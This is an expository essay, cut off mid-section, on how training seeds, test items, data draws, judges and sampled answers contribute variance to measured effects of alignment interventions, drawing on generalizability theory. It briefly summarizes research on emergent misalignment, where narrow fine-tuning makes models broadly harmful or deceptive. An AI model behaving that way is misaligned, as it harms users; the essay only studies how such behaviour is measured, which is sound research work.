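# Sources of Variance in Tests of Alignment Interventions

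## What the error bar on an alignment result usually covers

An alignment intervention is a change to an AI model's training or operation that is meant to make the model behave better. Most research on these interventions concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from a very large body of writing. A developer might fine-tune such a model (train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples), change its original training data, or add a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour while it runs. To test the change, researchers put the same questions to the altered model and to a baseline without the change, score the answers, and take the difference between the two scores as the effect.

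The measured effect of an intervention also depends on which questions the researchers asked, which answers the model happened to give, which grader scored them and which random seed was used in training. Each is a source of variance, because a different choice or draw would have changed the published number. Many papers attach an error bar to the effect, but in alignment research that bar often covers little besides variation between questions.

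In a typical result (the numbers here are invented), a team fine-tunes a model once on data meant to make it safer, then asks the original and fine-tuned models the same 400 questions. The original gives misaligned (harmful or deceptive) answers to 120 of them, or 30%, and the fine-tuned model to 88, or 22%. The team reports a fall of 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 12. This interval applies only to the one model that the team trained, although readers will naturally take it as the range for the fine-tuning method in general.

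### From training data to a score

Some of the variance in a result comes from random choices made in building the training data. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to give a model its values from the start of training. They had a second model write short moral reflections in the first person and inserted these into about a tenth of the main model's training documents. They chose at random which documents to take from a larger pool, which harmless ones would get a reflection, and where in each document to insert it. Another team following the same recipe would get different training text, and each version of the text produced this way is called a data draw.

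A grader can shape the data as well. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make models more helpful on sensitive questions without making them less safe. A model rewrites the question to bring out a harmless purpose, improves its own first answer, and then trains on the improved answers that a judge (a model that scores other models' answers) decides are good enough to keep. A different judge would have kept different examples and so produced a different model.

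The next source of variance is the training run. The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any newly added weights. Manoranjan and colleagues fine-tuned with seed 42, making three passes over the data at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) of 0.0001. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made one pass at a tenth of that rate. They studied emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow bad data such as insecure code, and fine-tuned eight starting models on each of thirteen datasets. The starting model also matters. The SHARD recipe made the Llama models more helpful but not the Mistral models.

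Then the researchers choose their questions, or items. Domingues and colleagues assembled 3,202 items. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study of whether deliberately eliciting a bad trait during training can suppress it afterwards, measures emergent misalignment with eight. The layout of the questions can matter as much as their content. When Minder and colleagues gave their small models multiple-choice questions, the models picked whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, so the researchers had to present every question in four orders to cancel this out.

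A language model also chooses its words partly at random, which creates sampling noise: the same model can answer the same question well once and badly the next time. Domingues and colleagues collected ten answers to each open-ended question, and *Inoculation Prompting* collected a hundred. When Minder and colleagues tried to trick a model into helping with something harmful, they took five answers and counted the attack as a success if any of the five was harmful. Averaging over the same five answers would have given a lower figure.

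Finally, papers grade answers differently. Domingues and colleagues had two judges score each answer from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned, and counted anything below 30 as misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* also uses a 100-point scale but sets the threshold at 50, so an answer that scores 40 is misaligned there and acceptable in the first paper. The two papers also differ on when an answer is too incoherent to count, with cut-offs of 50 and 30.

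### Variance, standard error and the bootstrap

Variance measures the spread of a set of numbers as the average squared distance from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the numbers themselves. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, or how far the estimate would typically move if the researchers repeated the study with fresh draws. For an average over *n* independent questions whose scores have standard deviation *s*, the standard error is *s*/√*n*. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Such intervals capture the true value about 95% of the time, provided that the standard error includes everything that varies from one study to the next.

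In the invented example, suppose the fine-tuned model did better than the original on 52 questions, worse on 20, and the same on the other 328. Scoring these as +1, −1 and 0 gives a mean of 32/400, or 8 points. The variance is 72/400 − 0.08², about 0.174, so the standard deviation is 0.417 and the standard error is 0.417/√400, or 2.1 points. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 4.1, so the interval runs from 4 to 12.

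Many researchers use a bootstrap instead of the formula. A computer draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the effect on this new set and repeats the procedure a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Every repetition reuses answers that one trained model has already given, so no one trains another model or asks the existing one new questions. This gives an item-only interval, which describes how the effect might have changed if the same model had faced other questions of the same kind.

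Bootstrapping over questions also captures sampling noise and a judge's random errors, because both affect each question separately and so add to the spread between questions. But resampling the questions cannot reveal a shift that they all share. A bad training run can cause such a shift by raising misalignment on many questions at once, and so can a judge that consistently overrates the style of the fine-tuned model.

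A rough formula shows what is missing. Let *v* be the variance of the true effect from one training run to another, and let *r* be the number of runs. Then

SE² ≈ *s*²/*n* + *v*/*r*

The item-only interval includes only the first term. Suppose the effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run, including this variation raises the standard error from 2.1 to about 3.7 points and widens the interval from 4–12 to roughly 1–15. More questions would hardly help, since with 4,000 of them the item-only interval shrinks to about ±1.3 points but the full interval is still about ±6. The team cannot estimate *v* from a single run, so to correct the interval they have to train again or use an estimate from someone who has.

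### What authors report

Minder and colleagues built their main intervals by resampling prompts or items 2,000 times. They state that these intervals leave out noise in the judge's labels, variation between training seeds, and variation from redrawing the five answers behind each attack score. The third omission is the mildest, because sampling noise already widens the spread between prompts. Expense probably kept them from repeating the training. The larger of their two experiments involved training models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (word fragments), and a second seed would have doubled the largest item in the budget.

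The omission affects how to read their results. After the same fine-tuning, the model with reflections from the start chose the risky option in moral dilemmas 18.2 points less often than the ordinary model. At the smaller scale, 1.7 billion parameters, the gap was only 2.2 points. The authors conclude that the benefit grows with scale. It may, but they compare single runs at each size, so some of the growth could be chance variation between runs. They argue that consistent benefits across evaluations and both scales suggest that the findings extend beyond one configuration. That argument is fair for findings that appeared at both scales, such as better adherence to the written principles, but weaker for the moral dilemmas.

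Manoranjan and colleagues did not have enough computing power to retrain every model from several seeds. They were testing seven models and several rival methods, and one round of training and evaluation took about 20 GPU-hours for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. Instead, they kept the trained weights of two models fixed and drew new answers to 50 prompts five times. The share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answer ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 66.0% to 75.5% for Phi-4. They write that this "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining", and they are right, because it measures sampling noise, which their bootstrap over prompts already reflects. Their main significance test has a similar limit. It compares three random thirds of the evaluation data with no retraining between them, so the thirds are not repetitions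 of the experiment.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of thirteen datasets, using a single seed for each of the 104 resulting models. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control with the same seed on the same prompts with harmless answers. They argue that the difference between the two therefore cannot come from training randomness. Sharing a seed does remove one reason for the models to differ, since both get the same random start. But the claim is too strong, because this does not show that the gap would be the same size from another start. A pattern that recurs across many models and datasets is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but a result for a single model and dataset could be.

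OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. In one arm, the researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well. A second arm used as many documents about AIs behaving badly, and a third skipped this step. All three then went through the same further training in reasoning, with one run per arm. On tests where the model acts as an agent, the researchers report that the three arms' average scores were "not significantly different", but they do not state which significance test they used or what their intervals cover.

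The missing variance matters less for a negative finding. Including it would only widen the intervals, so a difference that was not significant would remain so, though the study would be less able to rule out a real effect. The missing variance matters more for the positive differences. On one benchmark, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs scored as better aligned than the model that had read about good ones. The paper says it has no good explanation for results of this kind, but suggests that stories of misalignment may make such failures more salient to the model. The difference could also be chance variation between two single runs, which the design cannot rule out.

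Some papers do repeat the training. *Inoculation Prompting* gives error bars across three fine-tuning runs per setting, but it uses the same eight questions throughout, so the bars cover variation between runs but not the choice of questions. Outside alignment, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, give a good example of how to explain what an interval covers. They trained with three seeds, averaged the results for each problem, and bootstrapped over problems. They state that the intervals are conditional on the trained models and do not include variation between seeds, and they report the results for each seed separately.

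NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors which factors of variability their error bars capture, such as the random initialisation of a model. The version in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also includes an instruction to make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. In practice, a short answer is enough. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) answers "We show bootstrap 95 percent confidence intervals", which gives the method and the confidence level but not the factor of variability.

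The largest count of how many papers give fuller disclosure comes from Anand (2026), *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely benchmarks with an AI judge can tell systems apart. Anand ran five searches, fixed in advance, which returned 628 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2024 and 2026. An automated coder could process 312 of a random sample of 320, and 227 of those used an AI judge to compare systems. The count therefore covers papers that rely on AI judges, only some of which are alignment research.

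The automated coder found that 19.8% of the 227 papers state whether the authors ran their evaluation more than once. Anand also had a person code 30 papers without seeing the automated answers. Of those 30, the person counted five that state this (16.7%) and the automated coder counted six (20.0%). The two counts are close, but the sample is small, and five out of 30 is compatible with a share anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Anand puts the share of papers that report any kind of uncertainty at 46 to 67%, with the lower figure coming from the automated coding of the 227.

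These figures are for repeated evaluation, which takes much less compute than repeated training. They may be too high, since the coding also counted papers that called the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers. Anand gives no figure for repeated training. Anand discarded two earlier versions of the automated coder, which used simple text matching, because they could not distinguish training runs from evaluation runs.

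The evidence on alignment papers specifically is thin. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot for a larger study, in which a single coder examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or the remaining risk in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. A separate audit of eight alignment papers found almost no structured accounts of uncertainty, such as a list of unknowns or a numerical estimate of the remaining risk. The samples are tiny, but the findings fit the cases above, in which authors mostly acknowledge what their intervals leave out but lack the extra training runs to quantify it.

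## Generalizability theory and the claim being made

Schools have long had a version of this problem, since a pupil's essay mark depends on the question and the marker as well as on how well the pupil writes. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed generalizability theory to separate such influences, and set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Brennan, in *Generalizability Theory* (1992), still considered the book the most authoritative treatment of the subject, though too difficult for most beginners. Classical test theory, the older approach, treats a score as a true score plus a single error term, whereas generalizability theory divides the error by source. Researchers can then work out in advance whether more questions or more markers would reduce the error.

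### The terms of the theory

Brennan explains the theory with a hypothetical writing test. The pupil is the object of measurement, which is what the score should describe. The essay questions and the raters who mark the answers are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different. The facets are crossed if every rater marks the answers to every question, and raters are nested in questions if each question has its own raters.

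A G study (G for generalizability) collects scores over many pupils, questions and raters, and estimates how much variance comes from each source. In Brennan's example, real differences between pupils contribute 0.25, differences in question difficulty 0.06, and differences in rater strictness 0.02. Interactions contribute too, because the ranking of pupils changes from question to question (0.15) and slightly from rater to rater (0.04). A residual of 0.12 covers everything else.

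A D study (D for decision) uses these components to predict the precision of a planned test. It divides each component by the number of conditions averaged over. With three questions and two raters, the question component becomes 0.06/3, the rater component 0.02/2 and the residual 0.12/6. The use of the score determines which components count as error. If the score's level matters, as it does for a pass mark, every component except the pupil component counts. Their sum, 0.12 here, is the absolute error variance. If the school only wants to rank its pupils, a hard question or a strict rater doesn't affect the result, because it lowers every pupil's mark equally. The relative error variance therefore includes only the error components that involve pupils, and comes to 0.09.

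Both kinds of error occur in alignment research. "This model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time" describes a level. An effect is a difference between two models, so if both answered the same items, the general difficulty of those items cancels out.

Brennan also shows why the sources of variance must be separated. The test with three questions and two raters has a reliability of 0.74, which is the pupils' own variance divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error variance. Doubling the number of questions would raise the reliability to 0.82. A classical formula predicts 0.85 because it also shrinks the error from disagreement between raters, which extra questions do not reduce.

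Researchers must also decide which facets are random and which are fixed. A facet is random if the conditions in the study represent a larger set that the claim covers, and fixed if the claim covers only the conditions used. Brennan imagines a second investigator who has the same data but would reuse the same three questions every time. For this investigator, the absolute error falls from 0.12 to 0.05 and the reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88, but the investigator can no longer say anything about how the pupils would do on other questions. Fixing both facets would make the error zero by definition, although Brennan points out that "no measurement procedure is that precise."

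Which facets to fix depends on the claim being made and can't be determined from the data. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (2025), analyse 419 school texts that two raters marked on eight scales, such as spelling and organisation. If the claim is about writing as those eight scales define it, the scales are fixed. But teachers of second languages might use quite different scales, so for a claim about writing in general, the eight look more like a sample.

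In psychology, Clark made a related argument in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), criticising studies that drew conclusions about language in general from a small set of words, using statistics that allowed only for differences between the people tested. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the mistake with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. One reports that a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other that it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, but an analysis that treats the words as fixed supports only the first.

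Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), simulated experiments of this type and found that tests which allow for variation in only people or only words can exceed the intended false positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extended the criticism to tasks and research sites, and blamed many of psychology's problems on verbal claims that are broader than the statistics behind them. Alignment researchers usually make a similar mistake when they allow for variation between test items but not between training runs, much as psychologists tended to account for people but not words.

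### An effect measured over seeds and items

Suppose a team trains models with one recipe from *n*ₛ different seeds, puts the same *n*ᵢ items to each model, and collects *n*ᵣ answers per item. The baseline is a single existing model whose scores on these items the team treats as known. Subtracting the baseline's score on an item from the score of one answer gives one measurement of the effect:

effect = μ + *s* + *i* + *si* + *e*

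Here μ is the average effect over all the seeds and items that the claim covers, which is the number the team wants. The term *s*, which earlier stood for a standard deviation, is now how far one training run's effect differs from that average on all items alike. The term *i* is how much more or less the intervention helps on one item than on others, whichever run produced the model. The interaction *si* is specific to one run on one item, and the residual *e* is mostly sampling noise. All four terms are independent and average zero, and their variances σ²ₛ, σ²ᵢ, σ²ₛᵢ and σ²ₑ are the variance components.

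The team's estimate of μ is the average of all its measurements. Because the four terms are independent, their contributions to the variance of this average simply add, and an average of *n* independent draws has 1/*n* of the variance of a single draw. It remains to count the draws. All the answers from one model share the same value of *s*, so there are only *n*ₛ draws of it. All the runs face the same items, so there are *n*ᵢ draws of *i*. There are *n*ₛ*n*ᵢ draws of the interaction, one for each pairing of a run with an item, and a fresh residual for every answer. The variance of the average is therefore

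V = σ²ₛ/*n*ₛ + σ²ᵢ/*n*ᵢ + σ²ₛᵢ/(*n*ₛ*n*ᵢ) + σ²ₑ/(*n*ₛ*n*ᵢ*n*ᵣ)

The number of items appears in every term except the first, so adding items cannot bring V below σ²ₛ/*n*ₛ, which equals σ²ₛ for a single run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, warns that its 200 evaluation questions "do not provide 200 independent training seeds". Extra answers help even less because *n*ᵣ appears only in the last term, the only term Manoranjan and colleagues could learn about by redrawing answers from fixed weights.

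With one run, an item-only interval includes every term of V except the first. The interval is based on how much the items' effects vary around the run's average, and *s* cancels because it is part of both the effects and the average. The remaining variance between items is σ²ᵢ + σ²ₛᵢ + σ²ₑ/*n*ᵣ, and dividing it by *n*ᵢ gives the other three terms.

Suppose the variance components, in squared percentage points, are σ²ₛ = 16, σ²ᵢ = 400, σ²ₛᵢ = 100 and σ²ₑ = 1,600. The standard deviation of the effect between runs is then 4 percentage points. The residual variance is much larger than the variance between runs, but its size is ordinary for yes-or-no scoring. If a model misbehaves on an item 20% of the time, its single answers have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 1,600 squared percentage points.

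One run on 400 items, with one answer to each, has

V = 16 + 400/400 + 100/400 + 1,600/400 = 21.25

and so a standard error of 4.6 points. The item-only figure leaves out the 16 and comes to 2.3 points. The table compares this design with three ways of collecting five times as many answers.

| Design | Answers collected | Item-only standard error (points) | Full standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
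| 1 run, 400 items, 1 answer each | 400 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 run, 2,000 items, 1 answer each | 2,000 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 run, 400 items, 5 answers each | 2,000 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 runs, 400 items, 1 answer each | 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Adding 1,600 items cuts the item-only standard error by more than half but barely changes the full standard error. Training four more models halves the full standard error. A reader who saw only the item-only figures would wrongly conclude that the single run on 2,000 items is the most precise design.

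More items can even make a significance test less trustworthy. Suppose the recipe has no effect on average (μ = 0) and the effects are normally distributed. A team that tests one run on 400 items and uses the item-only standard error will report a significant effect about 33% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 2,000 items, the rate is about 63%. The model from that run probably does differ from the baseline, and more items make the difference easier to detect, but the difference is due to chance variation between runs.

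*Inoculation Prompting* makes the opposite omission, leaving out the variance from the choice of questions, which can matter just as much. If the invented variance components applied to its three runs, eight questions and hundred answers per question, the spread across runs would give a standard error of about 3.2 points. Including the choice of questions would raise it to 7.8, because σ²ᵢ/*n*ᵢ is 400/8 = 50. The smaller figure is right if the claim is only about those eight questions.

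The example assumed a fixed baseline, one of three designs distinguished by Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) in *The MultiBERTs*. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, from different seeds so that other researchers could study variation between training runs. A fixed baseline exists in only one version, so only the new model's seeds and the test items contribute uncertainty. In a paired design, each model with the intervention has a partner without it that started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) and therefore shares its seed. In an unpaired design, the models with the intervention and those without it have different seeds.

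Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two sides when their scores are positively correlated. Suppose each side's average score varies between seeds with a variance of 16. If the scores are uncorrelated, the variance of the difference is 16 + 16 = 32. If their correlation is 0.5, the variance falls to 32 − 2 × 0.5 × 16 = 16. For unpaired designs, Sellam and colleagues assume a correlation of zero, which overstates the error unless good seeds for one side tend to be bad seeds for the other, a pattern they see little reason to expect.

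They also offer the Multi-Bootstrap, which gives the full standard error without estimating each component. On each repetition, it draws new sets of seeds and items with replacement and recalculates the average. In a paired design, it keeps the two members of each pair together.

### Data draws, prompt wording and judges

When a team generates its training data afresh, the data draw becomes another facet alongside seeds and items. Training runs are nested in data draws because a seed does not mean the same thing on different data. The order that seed 42 gives to one set of examples has no counterpart in another. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), which matched four seeds across several training sets, cautions that matching the numbers "does not make the runs identical". If there are *n*ₜ data draws with *n*ₛ runs on each, the first term of V becomes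 σ²ₜ/*n*ₜ + σ²ₛ/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ), where σ²ₜ is the variance between data draws.

Training five seeds on one dataset thus leaves σ²ₜ at full size, whereas using a new dataset for each of the five runs divides both variance components by five and requires no more training. The team then cannot tell how much of the spread came from the data and how much from the seeds, but it does not need to know this to compute a valid interval for the effect.

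Prompt wording can be crossed with items or nested in them. If the team tries several versions of a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every question) on every item, wording is crossed with items and adds σ²ₚ/*n*ₚ to V. With only one version, that term stays at its full size, σ²ₚ, however many items there are. If the team instead writes separate paraphrases for each item, wording is nested in items, and its variance averages out as items are added.

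Judges are usually crossed with everything, since each one scores every answer, and they add σ²ⱼ/*n*ⱼ. A judge's strictness mostly cancels out of an effect if it is the same for both models. Any tendency to favour one model's style over the other's remains, and with a single judge, adding items will not average it away. Nesting can help. Brennan's third investigator gives each of the three essay questions its own pair of raters, so each pupil's six marks come from six people instead of two, and the relative error variance falls from 0.09 to 0.077. An alignment team could likewise divide its items between several judge models.

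| Facet | Usual arrangement | Main term in V |
|---|---|---|
| Data draws | Each contains its own training runs | σ²ₜ/*n*ₜ |
| Training runs | Nested in data draws | σ²ₛ/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ) |
| Items | Crossed with runs | σ²ᵢ/*n*ᵢ |
| System prompts | Crossed with runs and items | σ²ₚ/*n*ₚ |
| Judges | Crossed with runs, items and system prompts | σ²ⱼ/*n*ⱼ |
| Sampled answers | Nested in each combination of run, item and system prompt | σ²ₑ/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ*n*ᵢ*n*ₚ*n*ᵣ) |

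Every crossed facet also adds interactions with the others. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from the Stanford AIMS Lab, covers the case of models, items and raters, which has seven variance components. Adding another crossed facet makes fifteen. Few studies could estimate them all, so a team has to decide which facets its claim depends on.

### Claims about a checkpoint, a recipe and a method

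Sellam and colleagues separate a model "artifact", the particular set of weights that came out of one run, from the "procedure" that produced it. Alignment papers need a broader category as well, because many of them recommend a general technique. This gives three kinds of claim:

- A checkpoint claim is about one trained model. "This model gives misaligned answers less often than the baseline" is an example.
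- A recipe claim is about a training procedure with its settings specified, for instance that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on data generated in a certain way lowers misalignment by 8 points on average.
- A method claim is about a technique wherever people might apply it, such as that training on reflections about values makes language models safer.

For a checkpoint claim, items and sampled answers are random and the training run is fixed. For a recipe claim, training seeds are also random, as are data draws if the recipe includes generating the data. For a method claim, the starting model is random too, along with all the settings that another team might reasonably choose differently, such as the learning rate.

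The case against drawing a recipe claim from one run and an item-only interval rests on five premises.

1. A confidence interval supports a claim at its stated confidence only if its standard error includes variation between all the conditions that the claim covers.
2. A recipe claim covers training runs that the team did not make.
3. Training runs can differ by a shift in the effect that is common to all items.
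4. An item-only standard error leaves this shift out.
5. The scores from a single run contain no information about the size of such shifts.

If all five hold, the interval supports only the checkpoint claim. It omits more of the variance relevant to a method claim than to a recipe claim, because a method claim covers additional sources. Even the checkpoint claim is conditional on the judge and the prompt wording, which the interval normally treats as fixed.

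The premise most open to challenge is that runs differ by a common shift. For some recipes the shift may be too small to matter, but the evidence for that must come from other runs, either the team's own or published runs of similar training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, reports that its comparisons between recipes at first assumed, without checking, that running one recipe twice would give the same score. It goes on to describe repeated seeds as the control condition of the experiment, because they show how much scores move when the recipe stays the same.

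*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, disputes the last premise. It argues that one seed can be enough if signals within the trial show that the variance between seeds must be small. In its example, the standard deviation across prompts was only about 0.08, and the result moved by just 1.6 percentage points when the researchers changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. These are good reasons to trust the measurement of that model, but they do not bound the variance between training runs. A shift that raises every prompt's score equally leaves the spread across prompts unchanged, and it can persist at every temperature. The chapter's own list of exceptions comes close to the same conclusion. It rules out using a single seed to support a claim that a method is stable across runs or a 2-point gain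 in accuracy from training, and most alignment results are gains from training.

Authors can avoid the problem by stating the narrower claim. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026), a paper on language models and time-series data, notes that its intervals "do not describe variation across training runs".

### If the developer releases only one checkpoint

A developer might object that the other training runs are hypothetical. The company trains, tests and releases one model, and users will only ever use that set of weights, so variation between seeds has no bearing on their safety. On this view, the seed is a fixed facet and the item-only interval is correct.

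The objection is sound for the decision to release, and it is consistent with generalizability theory. If the claim is about one checkpoint, the quantity of interest is μ + *s* for that run, because the run's lucky or unlucky shift is a real property of the model that users will get. In the invented example, the right standard error is 2.3 points, and quoting 4.6 would overstate the uncertainty about the released model.

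The objection does not apply to the way researchers usually report their results. "Fine-tuning on this data reduces misalignment" is a recipe claim, and its readers want to know what will happen if they do the same. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes a similar point about using language models to grade essays and other writing. Treating three grader models as fixed raises the reliability of one design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure is valid only for claims about those three models' judgments. Kishore advises researchers to say which claim they are making.

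Developers seldom stop at the checkpoint claim. They decide whether to use the same recipe for the next model, and a fortunate seed will not carry over. They also cannot count on reusing the seed to recover the shift. *Decoupling Perception from Description* used seed 42 for its main training runs but did not make the graphics processors calculate reproducibly, so it warns that a new run on another system may not give identical weights. A checkpoint claim holds the saved weights fixed, and the seed number is not always enough to recreate them.

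If the developer trains several candidates and releases the best, noise in that model's scores probably helped it win. With the invented components, the best of five models on 400 items would have a measured effect about 1.1 points larger, on average, than its effect on new items. The item-only interval would be about the right width but centred too high. Testing the chosen model on new items corrects this.

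### Limits of the method

The formula for V treats the components as known, but in practice a team has to estimate them from very few levels of the facets that matter most. If five normally distributed runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.4 to 11.5 points. With three runs, it is about 2 to 25 points. Adding items cannot narrow these intervals, because they depend on the number of runs.

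Kishore shows the same thing with simulated ratings. Three models graded 120 responses under four wordings of the instructions, five times each, for 7,200 ratings. The estimated variance between the models' average scores was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The estimate for the four wordings was 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which cost little to add compared with extra training runs.

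A team that relies on its own few runs should therefore widen its interval. When the spread is estimated from five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to as much as 2.78, and the margin for the five-run design in the example grows from ±4.4 points to as much as ±6.2. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* notes that even if all four of its seeds favour one method, a two-sided sign test (which counts only the direction of each difference) cannot reach significance at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. The paper uses its bootstrap over the four runs only to describe them, and reports the result for each seed. Other authors with three or four runs could do the same.

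Variance estimates can also be negative, although a true variance cannot. The usual estimate of σ²ₛ is the variance between the runs' average scores minus the part expected from noise, which in the invented example is 100/400 + 1,600/400 = 4.25. If the variance between the averages is less than 4.25, the estimate is negative. With five runs, this would happen about 7% of the time even though the true standard deviation between runs is 4 points, and almost half the time if it were 1 point.

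*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, notes that researchers often set such estimates to zero in the D study. Doing so here would bring back the item-only interval, which would now appear to be supported by five runs. It is safer to report the range of values that the data allow. A single run gives no estimate. The overview uses Brennan's name for this situation, "the problem of one", in which a facet with one level is confounded with other effects, researchers leave it out of the D study, and the resulting error figures are biased.

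A similar confounding affects designs with one answer per item. The Stanford AIMS Lab explains that we cannot tell from a single answer whether a model is unusually good at an item or was lucky, so the interaction and the residual cannot be separated. This does not affect the standard error of the design the team used, because the two components have the same divisor when *n*ᵣ is 1, but it prevents the team from predicting how much additional answers per item would help.

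Variance poorly summarizes a recipe that usually works but occasionally goes badly wrong. The failure rate is more informative, but it is also hard to establish from a few runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that if a behavior occurs in none of eight runs, its true rate could still be as high as 37%. A team whose eight fine-tuned models all behaved well therefore could not rule out that a third of future runs would produce models that behave badly.

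The theory also assumes that the levels of a random facet resemble a random sample from a larger set. This is reasonable for seeds, which a computer can generate without limit, but doubtful for model families such as Llama or Mistral, because there are only a few, researchers choose the ones they can get, and their training data overlap. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) treated the choice of model as a random facet in a study where sixteen language models rated school lessons. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with human experts' ratings, which Hardy and Kim attribute largely to shared pretraining (initial training on large amounts of text). Sixteen models with correlated errors provide less information about models in general than sixteen independent draws would.

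For a method claim, it is therefore often better to treat model families as fixed and report each one separately. The recipe of Manoranjan and colleagues helped with Llama but not with Mistral. Someone deciding whether to try it would find those two results side by side more useful than an average with a standard error computed from only two families.

Errors that all the conditions share do not show up as error. Kishore built such a flaw into the simulated ratings by making every grader model reward longer responses more than the human raters did. The variance components, reliability figures and usual measures of agreement with human raters did not reveal the flaw, and it added to the apparent signal. Kishore found it only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with response length.

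## Evaluation questions and sampled answers

An item-only interval includes both the variance from the choice of questions and the sampling noise in the answers, so a team can calculate its width correctly without separating the two. To narrow the interval, the team needs to know which source is larger, because sampling more answers to the same questions reduces only the sampling noise.

Most current advice on variance from questions and sampled answers goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Based on that assumption, the paper recommends computing the standard error across questions, allowing for questions that come in related groups, drawing several answers to each question, and comparing two models question by question.

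### Separating questions from answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the two sources on many benchmarks, using the law of total variance. Let *A* be the score of one answer, *x* the question, and ε the random draws that produced the answer. Then

Var(*A*) = Var*ₓ*(E*ε*[*A*]) + E*ₓ*(Var*ε*[*A*])

The first term is the variance of the model's average score across questions. The second is the average variance among answers to the same question. Suppose a test has two equally common kinds of question, and a model misbehaves 10% of the time on one and 50% on the other. The two average scores are each 0.2 from their mean of 0.3, so the first term is 0.04. The second is the mean of 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. They add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a single yes-or-no score with a mean of 0.3 (0.3 × 0.7).

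Wang calls the first term "data noise" and the second "prediction noise". "Data" here means the test questions, so data noise does not include variance from redrawing the training data.

Averaging *K* answers to each question divides the sampling term by *K* and does not change the question term. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the question term is 1/12 and the sampling term is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

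Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. At that setting, the model always picks its most likely next word. In a true-or-false version of the same example, it would always succeed on questions where its chance of success was above one half and always fail on the rest. This removes the sampling noise but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the average score also shifts, from 67% to 75%. For agents, which work through a task in many steps, zero temperature does not make the results repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports variation of more than 1.5 percentage points at that setting and traces it to small differences early in a run that lead to different strategies later.

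Estimating the two terms requires at least two answers per question. The spread of the question averages overstates the question term because each average still contains 1/*K* of the sampling noise, which the team has to subtract. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers to each. Without the correction, estimates of the question term for the difference between two models were off by about 70%, and adding questions did not reduce the error.

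Many teams estimate sampling noise by repeating the whole evaluation a few times and measuring the spread of the overall scores, as Manoranjan and colleagues did with five redraws. Wang shows that this wastes information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, this estimate had about 500 times the variance of one computed within each question and then averaged across questions.

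### Paired comparison

If the altered model and its baseline answered the same questions, the variance of the difference between their scores on one question is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

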